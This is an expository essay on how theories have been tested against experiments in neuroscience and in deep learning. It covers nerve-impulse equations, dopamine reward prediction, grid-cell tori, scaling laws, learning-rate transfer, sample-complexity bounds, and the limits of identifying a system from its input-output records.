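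There may still be a reason to expect simplicity in living things. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that evolution would have difficulty producing a control circuit in which each of hundreds of parameters governed a different important feature. They also raise the less encouraging possibility that scientists find simple laws because they choose to study systems in which they can already see a pattern.

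## Theory-led experiments on brains and artificial networks

Physiologists have had equations for a single nerve fibre since 1952, though no one has them for a whole brain. These equations are still the best example of a theory about nerve cells that passed quantitative tests.

### The speed of the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a fibre's outer membrane, and it travels along the fibre. It is hard to study because the voltage changes how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane, and the movement of the ions changes the voltage. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley got around this problem with the voltage clamp. The experimenter suddenly changes the voltage across the membrane and then holds it constant, as *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains. The current then shows how the membrane's permeability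 changes over time at that voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a squid fibre nearly half a millimetre thick, wide enough to take an electrode along its inside.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, wrote the current as a sum of four parts:

I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + g_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + g_L·(V − V_L).

The first part charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium ions, sodium ions and a small leak. V is the voltage measured from its resting value, and V_K is the voltage at which the potassium current stops. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane has opened to each kind of ion. They change at rates that depend only on the voltage, for example

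dn/dt = α(V)·(1 − n) − β(V)·n.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the functions α and β to fit the clamp records. They raised n to the fourth power because that gave the potassium current roughly the right delay. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the complication.

Up to this point the work was curve fitting. They then calculated what the fibre would do without the clamp. For a travelling impulse, the equations contain one unknown constant, K, which depends on the speed. With a wrong value of K the calculated voltage runs off towards plus or minus infinity. With the right value, 10.47 per millisecond, it rises, falls and returns to rest. The speed follows from

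speed = √(K·a/(2RC)),

where a is the radius of the fibre, R the resistance of the fluid inside it and C the capacity of its membrane to hold charge. With the values of a, R and C measured on one particular fibre, the formula gives 18.8 metres a second. The impulse in that fibre travelled at 21.2 metres a second, so the calculation was about 11 percent too low.

The clamp records contained no travelling impulses, so this tested the equations on a different kind of case from those used to fit them. Hodgkin and Huxley did not adjust any constants afterwards, and they pointed out that doing so would have been very difficult, because they could rarely tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the solution. The equations also gave the shape of the impulse, the period after it in which the fibre does not respond, and a threshold of about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the experiment.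 But the calculated exchange of potassium ions during an impulse was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation.

Hodgkin and Huxley were cautious about the mechanism. They first thought that a negatively charged carrier molecule takes sodium across the membrane. This implied a large outward current just before the inward one, and they dropped that version of the idea when the clamp records did not show it. They wrote that the equations' success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they then had in mind, and that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. None of their papers mentions ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, although some later accounts, such as *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, credit them with postulating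 these channels.

Hodgkin and Huxley argued that some part of the membrane with a large electric charge must move when the voltage changes. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded the tiny current from this movement in 1973. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed that ion channels exist, and in 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel and found four identical subunits around a pore. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the fourth power in their equations for convenience, though it now looks like a discovery because it matches the number of subunits. Biologists needed new instruments to see what the membrane contains, much as astronomers had to look for Neptune and Vulcan to find out whether they existed.

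### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

The best-known theory of what a type of brain cell computes came partly from research on learning machines. In the 1980s Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto developed a method by which a machine learns to predict reward from differences between its successive predictions. The prediction error at time t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

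where r_t is the reward received, s_t is the learner's situation, V is the future reward it expects from a situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. After each step the learner adds a small fraction of δ_t to V(s_t).

Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. Before learning, V is 0 everywhere, so the juice produces an error of 1. After learning, the unexpected light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now comes at the light. At the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

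Wolfram Schultz had recorded from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the cells behave as this equation predicts. They fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue meant juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

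Many of these recordings predate the theory's application to dopamine, so the theory was explaining known results, as Einstein's theory of gravity did with the motion of Mercury. Later experiments tested the dopamine theory more severely. It implies that if a light already predicts juice completely, an animal should learn nothing about a sound later added to the light, because there is no error to learn from. Animals do largely ignore the added cue, and in 2001 Schultz's group found that dopamine cells largely do not respond to it either. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine cells in rats at the moment of the expected reward, creating an artificial error, and the rats then learned about the added cue.

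Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction error. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar solution at random times. They interpreted the standard theory as predicting that dopamine release would not grow as the drops became familiar, but it did. They proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine signals the causes. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues replied with experiments in which extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward. They found that a prediction-error model explained the dopamine signals better than the backward-looking account, provided the model divided up the animal's situation correctly.

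The equation does not specify what counts as a situation s, so the theorist has to decide, for example, whether it includes the time since the last reward. Different choices give different predictions, which makes the general theory hard to refute, although each version of it makes definite predictions. A single error signal also does not explain why some dopamine cells respond to movement or to unpleasant events.

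### Rings and doughnuts

Some cells in a rat's brain fire whenever the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is. In the mid-1990s several groups of theorists proposed that these cells act as if they stood in a ring, ordered by preferred direction. Each cell excites those with similar preferences and inhibits the rest. In a simple version, the strength of the connection between cells that prefer directions θ₁ and θ₂ is

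w = −A + B·cos(θ₁ − θ₂),

with A and B positive. For suitable values of A and B, the ring settles into a single bump of activity. The bump can sit anywhere on the ring, so its position can store a direction. Theorists call such a network a continuous attractor, because activity that starts elsewhere is drawn towards one of a continuous range of stable patterns.

The theory implies that there should be a single bump, which persists when the animal cannot see and moves round the ring when the animal turns. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in fruit flies in 2015. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball in a virtual scene, and recorded a brain structure whose cells are physically arranged in a ring. The bump followed the fly's turns and persisted in darkness, although it slowly drifted. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second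 bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the new one stayed after they turned the light off. Later maps of the fly's wiring showed connections of the kind the theory requires.

Grid cells extend the idea to two dimensions. A grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which together form a triangular lattice. If a rat walks one lattice spacing in certain directions, the whole group of cells returns to the same pattern of activity, like a video game character who leaves one edge of the screen and reappears at the opposite edge. The group's activity patterns therefore form a surface that joins up with itself in two directions. This surface is a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Attractor models from 2006 onwards implied that the group's activity should always lie on a torus, even during sleep, because the connections between the cells produce it. In rival models,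 each cell forms its own pattern from its inputs, so the torus could disappear when those inputs change.

Richard Gardner and colleagues tested this in 2022, using probes that record many hundreds of grid cells at once in rats. The activity of n cells at any moment is a point in n-dimensional space, and the team used a mathematical method that counts holes in the cloud of these points. They found two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, as in a torus. The cells kept their positions on the torus when the rats moved to another enclosure and when they slept, as the attractor models had predicted.

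The torus is good evidence that the cells are linked to one another, but it does not reveal the wiring, because different connections could produce the same surface. No one has a wiring diagram for the rat's grid cells like the one for the fly. In 2025 Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported that the position represented by grid cells repeatedly sweeps outwards from the animal, alternately to the left and right. The original attractor models had not predicted this, although theorists have since added a mechanism that produces it.

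### Two theories of consciousness

Theories with a wider scope have been harder to test. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* on an adversarial collaboration, an experiment that supporters of two rival theories of consciousness had helped to design. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network whose parts strongly constrain one another, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly activates and broadcasts information about it to other areas.

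Researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiment and registered the predictions beforehand. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them by functional magnetic resonance imaging and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active, and synchronised with each other, for as long as the picture was visible. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

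Activity at the back of the cortex did last as long as the picture, but the team did not find the sustained synchrony. From the prefrontal cortex, they could tell what category of picture a person saw, but not which way a face or object was turned, although people see both. The burst predicted when the picture disappeared was mostly missing. The consortium concluded that the results challenged key parts of both theories.

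Supporters of the two theories disagreed about how much the failures mattered. In September 2023, after the first public presentation of the results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that news reports treated the experiment as support for the theory although it had not tested the theory's central claims. The theory defines an exact quantity of integrated information, Φ, but no one can calculate it for a human brain. Its supporters therefore needed extra assumptions to make predictions about brain areas, and they can blame a failed prediction on those assumptions.

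Preregistration prevented either side from changing its predictions after seeing the data, but it could not make the predictions more exact. Both theories predicted where and when activity would appear, but not how much. Such predictions are much easier to get right by luck than a number such as 43 arcseconds, as Meehl argued about psychology.

### Learning rates in wide networks

Researchers can measure every variable in an artificial network as it learns, and can rerun an experiment from the same starting point as often as they like. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) therefore see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of these networks.

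One theory of this kind already has an engineering use. Engineers must choose a network's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Finding a good value means training the network many times, which is too expensive for the largest networks, and the best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one.

The theory begins with the effect of widening a layer, which means adding units to it. Each unit adds up contributions from the n units in the layer before. At the start of training, these contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n. But a training step changes them in a coordinated way, and the changes add up in proportion to n. Engineers who use Adam, a common training method, must therefore make the learning rate of the middle layers proportional to 1/n to keep the effect of a step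 the same at every width. Other layers need different corrections. The full set of rules is called Maximal Update Parametrization, or µP. With these rules, the best base learning rate should be about the same for narrow and wide networks.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In a small image network with the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. The team then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much computing as the training. This shows that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best possible,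 because tuning the large model directly would have taken too much computing.

Later measurements have cast doubt on this explanation. µP assumes that each update lines up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this factor while training language models and found that it soon fell to about one at every width. µP's reduction of the learning rate for wide networks was therefore a mistake for the rest of training. In practice, the mistake was corrected by weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The version of weight decay that works best with µP gradually cancels the reduction. The ordinary version leaves it in place, and learning rates transferred poorly when the team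 used it. The team could get most of the benefit of µP just by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training.

A prediction that is right only because something else made up for an error may fail when conditions change, as with Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports such a failure. When training text grew in proportion to model size, as is common in practice, the best learning rate under µP drifted downwards as width increased. The theory assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows, but in this case it did not.

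### Scaling laws and Kepler's laws

The most influential regularities in artificial networks came from fitting curves. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does so. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, a basic scaling law has the form

L = L∞ + A·X^(−α),

where X is the number of weights, the amount of training text or the amount of computing. L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of X removes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that such curves hold over many orders of magnitude, and companies now use them to decide how large a model to train.

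Simon and colleagues list scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm as regularities that people found before they could explain them. The comparison is reasonable, but scaling laws are less exact than Kepler's third law, in which the exponents are 2 and 3 for every planet. For the Chinchilla models, the original researchers found an exponent of 0.28 for the amount of text. A later team fitted reconstructed data from the same models and got 0.37. Halving the part of the loss above L∞ would take about 12 times as much text with the first exponent and about 6.5 times as much with the second.

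Scaling-law estimates depend heavily on how researchers fit them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out L∞ can make an exponent look less than half its true size. A survey described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models, which engineers would like to rely on before paying for a large one. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one setting to another.

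Kepler's third law became part of a theory when Newton derived it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempt a similar derivation of the exponent that relates loss to the amount of text. They start from two measurable properties of language. The first is that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The second is that the next token becomes easier to predict with more of the preceding text. After n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls roughly as n^(−γ).

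A training text of P tokens contains random fluctuations of size about 1/√P. A model can detect a connection at distance n only if it is larger than these fluctuations, so the longest useful distance n* satisfies

(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), which gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, most of its remaining removable loss comes from tokens further back. That loss is about (n*)^(−γ), so it falls as

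P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained networks on different amounts of each text. The predictions had no adjustable constants, and the measured exponents agreed with them within their errors over most of the fitted range.

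The test is good but has two limitations. First, the team estimated γ from the errors of trained networks, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. The theory's input and the result it predicts therefore both come from trained networks, although networks of several designs gave consistent values of γ. Second, the useful distances in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models can take in over 100,000.

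A rival theory gives different numbers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents have little to do with language. In their account the loss is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures how long training has lasted, m is the width of the network and ℓ is its number of layers. The exponent of one third comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. Since the number of weights is about 12m²ℓ, a network that keeps the same proportions as it grows has a width and depth proportional to the cube root of its size. The exponent for size is therefore one third too. When a model sees each piece of text only once, more text means longer training, so the exponent for text is also one third. Only the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the details.

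Liu and Gore show that the formula fits three families of language models, including Chinchilla. But fits with freely varying exponents also work well, so the agreement is not a severe test of the value one third. Simon and colleagues had written two months earlier that the observed exponents do not appear to be simple fractions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes fitted exponents as depending more on the data than on the network's design, which also counts against Liu and Gore.

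For the children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent means that halving the removable loss takes about 42 times as much text, whereas an exponent of one third means 8 times. Both theories may be right, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by their data, while Liu and Gore believe that ordinary training is limited by the number of steps. One could test this by training longer on the same text, since the loss should keep falling if Liu and Gore are right about ordinary training.

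Other results make it harder to identify a single cause. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained models to predict random walks on networks of points, and scaling laws fitted the results nearly as well as they fit language, sometimes better. Scaling laws can therefore arise from data that lack the structure of language. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a law relating loss to model width for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text. Several mechanisms probably produce the same kind of curve, in which case a good fit is not enough to identify the mechanism responsible.

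### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network changes during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move, and would predict averages instead of following every weight.

One of their examples concerns the size of training steps. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the valley's curvature. A step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than the last, so training should break down. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image network, using all the training data at each step. The sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

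The simple calculation gives the right number but does not explain why training doesn't fail there. Later theorists showed that the growing oscillations reduce the curvature again by pushing the network towards flatter parts of the landscape. No one can yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Learning mechanics even has conservation laws. Take a network with two weights whose output is w₂w₁x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the network has a symmetry. If training proceeds in very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, with the same factor for both. It follows that

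w₁² − w₂² = constant.

Larger networks have similar laws, though real training breaks them slightly and predictably because it takes finite steps. Krioukov's complaint that people who study complex systems have no symmetries to start from therefore applies less to artificial networks than to brains. But these symmetries come from how engineers write down the network, and they do not determine what it learns.

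*Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) proposes a broader programme that combines physics, neuroscience and AI. It gives an example of what physicists have already contributed. In a loss landscape with a billion dimensions, a point is a valley only if the ground rises in every dimension, which is extremely unlikely unless the point is already near the bottom. This may explain why training can reach a low loss instead of getting stuck in a valley far above the lowest point, but it does not explain why the trained network works on new cases.

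Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is less optimistic about the current state of the field, arguing that most AI researchers start from something that works and try variations on it, and seldom set out to test a prediction. Their predictions usually hold only in closely related settings, unlike those of Newton's law of gravity.

### Why the successes are narrow

The successful theories concern one kind of nerve fibre, one chemical signal, an animal's heading and position, or the average error of a network. None of them is a theory of general intelligence. The theory-first method may suit only such well-isolated subjects, or it may not have had enough time.

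The delays between theory and test favour the second explanation. Theorists proposed the ring about twenty years before anyone saw the bump in a fly, and about sixteen years passed before probes could record enough cells to test the torus. Simon and colleagues add that modern networks are recent and that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop.

Slow instruments are at most part of the explanation. Researchers can already record everything in artificial networks, yet their theories still cover only small pieces of the system. The consciousness experiment also had plenty of data. Its main weakness was that neither theory made a numerical prediction, which better scanners would not have changed. The essayist mptouzel, who spent about ten years in computational neuroscience, blames part of the problem on theorists' preference for models they can solve. The brain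 has too many possible mechanisms for researchers to find the important ones by studying only those with easy mathematics.

If youth were the main reason, successful theories should grow in scope, and some have. Theorists extended the ring to the torus, and an equation for learning machines turned out to describe cells in monkeys. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) describes attempts to go further with models built on the measured connections between areas of the cortex. One such model, published in 2015, implied that areas higher in the cortical hierarchy respond more slowly. Recordings from monkeys and mice support this, although some of the monkey data came out the year before the model. When a monkey wrongly reports seeing a faint stimulus, activity in its prefrontal cortex seems to build up gradually. Another model predicts that the activity jumps suddenly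 on each trial, and that the gradual rise appears only when researchers average trials with jumps at different times. No one has tested this prediction yet.

These extensions go from one circuit to a similar one, or from one area to several. They do not yet explain why some systems learn so much better than others. Ganguli points out that a person hears or reads about 100 million words while growing up, whereas engineers train large language models on about ten trillion. Researchers have many conjectures about this 100,000-fold difference, but no theory from which they can derive it.

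## Mathematical results on what input-output records can determine

The number of examples needed depends partly on how many possibilities the learner must rule out. For a box of switches, we can count those possibilities exactly.

### Counting the possible functions

A function here is a complete list of outputs, one for each possible input. A row of n switches, each up or down, has 2ⁿ settings. The lamp can be on or off in each setting, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. Two switches give 4 settings and 16 functions. The ten switches on the sealed box give 1,024 settings and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, a number with 309 digits.

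Each setting an investigator observes rules out half of the functions still possible, those with the wrong output for that setting. After the investigator has seen three of the four settings of a two-switch box, two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the fourth. With the ten-switch box, after the investigator has seen all 512 settings with the tenth switch down, 2⁵¹² functions remain. For any setting with that switch up, the lamp is on in exactly half of them.

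The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this point. If every function is equally likely to be the true one, all learning methods do equally well on average in unseen cases. For a lamp, they are right half the time on average, so a method that continues the pattern in the log does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

Learning can still work despite the theorem, because nearly all the functions in that average have no pattern. Writing out a ten-switch function in full takes 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in 16 million of these functions has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. If most of the functions that matter in practice have short descriptions, a learner that favours such functions will beat chance.

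Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that determines how a learning method extends from seen cases to unseen ones. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits natural photographs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular function that a computer can calculate, even though no model is best for all of them. Experimenters have measured inductive biases in trained networks, but no theorem guarantees that a given bias suits the world. Guerzhoy follows David Hume in treating the success of induction as a fact about the universe that could have been otherwise.

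### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate functions that includes the true one. The examples come independently from a single source, and the learner picks any candidate that fits them all. Let ε be the tolerated error, the share of new cases from the same source that the chosen function may get wrong. Let δ be the tolerated chance that unrepresentative examples lead the learner to a function with an error above ε.

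A candidate with an error above ε fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is itself no more than e^(−εm). If |H| is the number of candidates, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is therefore below |H|·e^(−εm). This is no greater than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A box with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. The table shows how many examples the formula requires if ε and δ are both 0.01.

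| Candidates | Number of candidates | Examples required |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 2^1,048,576 | about 72.7 million |
| Functions with a 100-bit description in some agreed code | 2^100 | about 7,400 |
| Staircase wiring of some of the switches, the rest being dummies | 2^20 | about 1,850 |

If all functions are allowed, the formula gives about 69 examples per setting. That number is always enough, but fewer may be enough too. A learner who memorised the outputs would need between four and five million random examples, because some settings would come up repeatedly before others came up at all. Memorising works only if the learner has seen nearly every setting, whereas with 2^100 candidates, the learner can be right about almost all the settings after seeing fewer than 1 percent of them.

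Restricting the candidates causes this difference, and a theory can provide such a restriction. The staircase guess cuts the candidates to 2^20 and also helps an investigator choose experiments. An investigator who can choose the switch settings needs only 20, each with a different switch up and the others down, because the lamp then comes on only if that switch is wired in.

A false theory can rule out as many candidates as a true one, but the guarantee then fails because it assumes that H contains the true function. If no candidate fits the examples, the learner can tell that something is wrong. But a false candidate may fit every example in the log, as a model that ignores the tenth switch does.

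### When the new cases come from elsewhere

The error in the formula is the error rate on cases from the same source as the examples. Suppose one of the 20 switches was up in only 1 percent of the logged cases. A model that ignores that switch is wrong at most 1 percent of the time and meets the required standard. In a building where the switch is always up, the same model may be wrong every time.

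Researchers call a difference between the cases used for fitting and the cases met later a distribution shift. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on the harm it can do. For a function h in the set H,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidates in H, between how often the two disagree on the old cases and how often they disagree on the new ones. λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single candidate in H achieves. It is large if no candidate has a low error rate on both.

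In the ten-switch box, suppose the tenth switch is always down in the old cases and always up in the new ones. Let H contain the full staircase wiring and a version without the tenth switch. The two candidates never disagree among the old cases and always disagree among the new, so D is 1. The full wiring is right everywhere, so λ is 0. For the version without the tenth switch, the old error is 0, and the formula gives

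new error ≤ 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

This is no guarantee at all, since an error can't exceed 1, and the model is in fact wrong in every new case.

A researcher can often estimate D before using a model, because the estimate requires only the new inputs, not the correct outputs. Estimating λ requires correct outputs from the new setting, or a reason to believe that one rule governs both settings, such as Newton's claim that the same gravity acts on apples and planets. A theory can also lower D by ruling out candidates, which leaves fewer pairs that could disagree. Without such help, a model that scores high on old cases can still fail on new ones, and experimenters have measured many such failures in trained networks.

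### Machines that behave alike

Even a complete record of a system's inputs and outputs may not reveal its mechanism. Identifiability is the question of whether data could, even in principle, single out one model from its rivals. In a 1956 paper, the computer scientist Edward Moore studied this question for finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, quotes Moore as describing them "from the experimental point of view". The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but cannot open the machine.

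Two machines can differ inside and still give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. For example, machines A and B each have one button and one lamp. Machine A contains a wheel with two positions, 0 and 1, and machine B contains a wheel with four positions, 0 to 3. Every press moves the wheel on by one position, and after the last position it returns to 0. The lamp is on in the odd positions. Both wheels start at 0, so in both machines the lamp goes on, off, on, off for as long as anyone keeps pressing.

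An experimenter who can open the machines can distinguish them by jamming a wheel. If the wheel of machine B sticks at position 3, the lamp goes on, off and on again, then stops responding. No jam in machine A produces this result, because its wheel can stick only before the first press or immediately after it.

Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same result but behave differently in a longer experiment. For example, a machine might alternate like A and B for a million presses and then leave the lamp on for good. An upper limit on the number of states removes this difficulty, so here too the candidates must be restricted before the record can settle anything. Theorists can also work out the smallest machine with a given behaviour, which is unique apart from the names of its states, but the real device may be larger, like machine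 B.

Another of Moore's results concerns machines whose design the experimenter already knows. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states that in some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Suppose a machine has a red button, a blue button and a lamp that is off in states a, b and c. The red button lights the lamp from a or c but not from b. The blue button lights it from c, but moves both a and b to c without lighting it. Red therefore separates a from b, and blue separates a from c. But pressing red first moves a and c to the same lit state, after which no further test can tell which of the two the machine started in. Pressing blue first likewise makes it impossible to tell a from b. If the machine started in a, the experimenter can never be sure of that without a second copy in the same state. Neuroscientists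 face a similar problem when a test changes the animal they are testing.

de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij describe the step from observed behaviour to the processes that could plausibly produce it as a core inference problem for cognitive scientists. As with Marr's cash register, different procedures can give the same answers, and different devices can carry out the same procedure. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, show how many theories this can leave open. If 𝒜 is the set of procedures that produce a behaviour and ℐ the set of ways to build them physically, there may be as many as |𝒜| × |ℐ| theories to choose from.

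### Kalman's result on linear systems

In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed exactly how much a record reveals about a linear system. In such a system, the internal state x at each step depends on the previous state and the input u, and the output y depends on the state:

x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·u_k,  y_k = C·x_k.

The tables of numbers A, B and C describe the system. An engineer can replace the state x with z = T·x, where T is any reversible change of coordinates. The tables become TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹, but the outputs stay the same for every input. Kalman proved that a complete record determines the system except for this choice of coordinates, as long as the input can influence every part of the state and every part of the state influences the output. Parts that fail either condition do not affect the record.

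The choice of coordinates may sound like a technicality, but it can decide whether the parts of a system interact. Imagine two quantities, p and q, that fade separately. At each step, their new values are

p′ = 0.9p + u,  q′ = 0.5q + u,

and the output is p + q. Now write s for p + q and d for p − q. The same system becomes

s′ = 0.7s + 0.2d + 2u,  d′ = 0.2s + 0.7d,

and the output is s. In the first description the parts are independent and both receive the input. In the second the input reaches only one part, and the two parts drive each other. After a single pulse of size 1, both descriptions give outputs of 2, 1.4 and 1.06.

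Better measurements would eventually separate the two decay rates in the earlier example of radioactive decay, but here even perfect measurements of the output could not distinguish the two descriptions. They do show that the system has two internal quantities, and that any disturbance is a mixture of two parts, which shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 times their size at each step. A model fitted to a record can therefore establish the facts about the inside of a system that are the same in every description that fits.

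An experimenter can settle the rest by intervening inside the system. If the experimenter holds the second quantity at zero, the description with independent parts gives outputs of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 after the pulse, while the description with interacting parts gives 2, 1.4 and 0.98. The experiment adds a new kind of case, because the record of ordinary behaviour contained none in which anyone held a part fixed.

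Some basic questions about which circuit in an artificial network suffices for a given behaviour are computationally intractable in the worst case, even when researchers can observe and change every unit.

### Why similar states rarely return

In a deterministic system, the present state fixes what happens next. A forecaster with a long record could therefore predict without a model by finding a past state close to the present one and assuming that events will follow the same course. The method depends on finding a close match. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried it with old weather charts in the 1960s.

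Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system confined to a limited range of states will almost always come back near its starting state. According to Kac's lemma, a later result described in *The prediction of future from the past* (2012), the mean time to return to a region is the inverse of the probability of being in it. A system that spends 1 percent of its time in a region therefore returns to it every 100 steps on average.

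Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, apply this to forecasting. Suppose the state of a system varies in D effective dimensions, and a good match has to lie within a fraction r of the full range in each of them. The probability of a match is then proportional to r^D, so the waiting time grows as

(1/r)^D.

If r is 0.05, this comes to 8,000 steps for D = 3 and about ten trillion for D = 10. At one observation a day, ten trillion steps would take 28 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

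The formula describes how the wait grows but leaves out a constant that depends on the system. In simulations of a simplified climate model reported by Hosni and Vulpiani, finding a match to within 1 percent took a record of around 100 states when D was about 3.1 and around a billion when D was about 6.6. Both numbers are some 10,000 times smaller than (1/r)^D, but the second is ten million times the first, as the formula predicts.

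Tides have only three or four effective dimensions, according to *Prediction and Inference*. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin could predict water levels at a port by fitting 10 or 20 regular waves to past measurements there. The atmosphere has far more effective dimensions. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (Popovich, 2026) cites the meteorologist Huug van den Dool's estimate that a forecaster would need about 10³⁰ years of records to find a past weather pattern that matches the current one over a hemisphere to within measurement error.

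Popovich also measured waiting times in Lorenz's three-variable chaotic system, which has a D of about 2.05. On average, a match within 20 percent of the system's typical variation took 222 steps, one within 10 percent took 607, and one within 5 percent took 1,636. Each halving of the tolerance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, whereas the formula gives a factor of 4.1 for very close matches. A separate measurement that included closer matches gave an exponent of 1.79, nearer to the theoretical 2.05.

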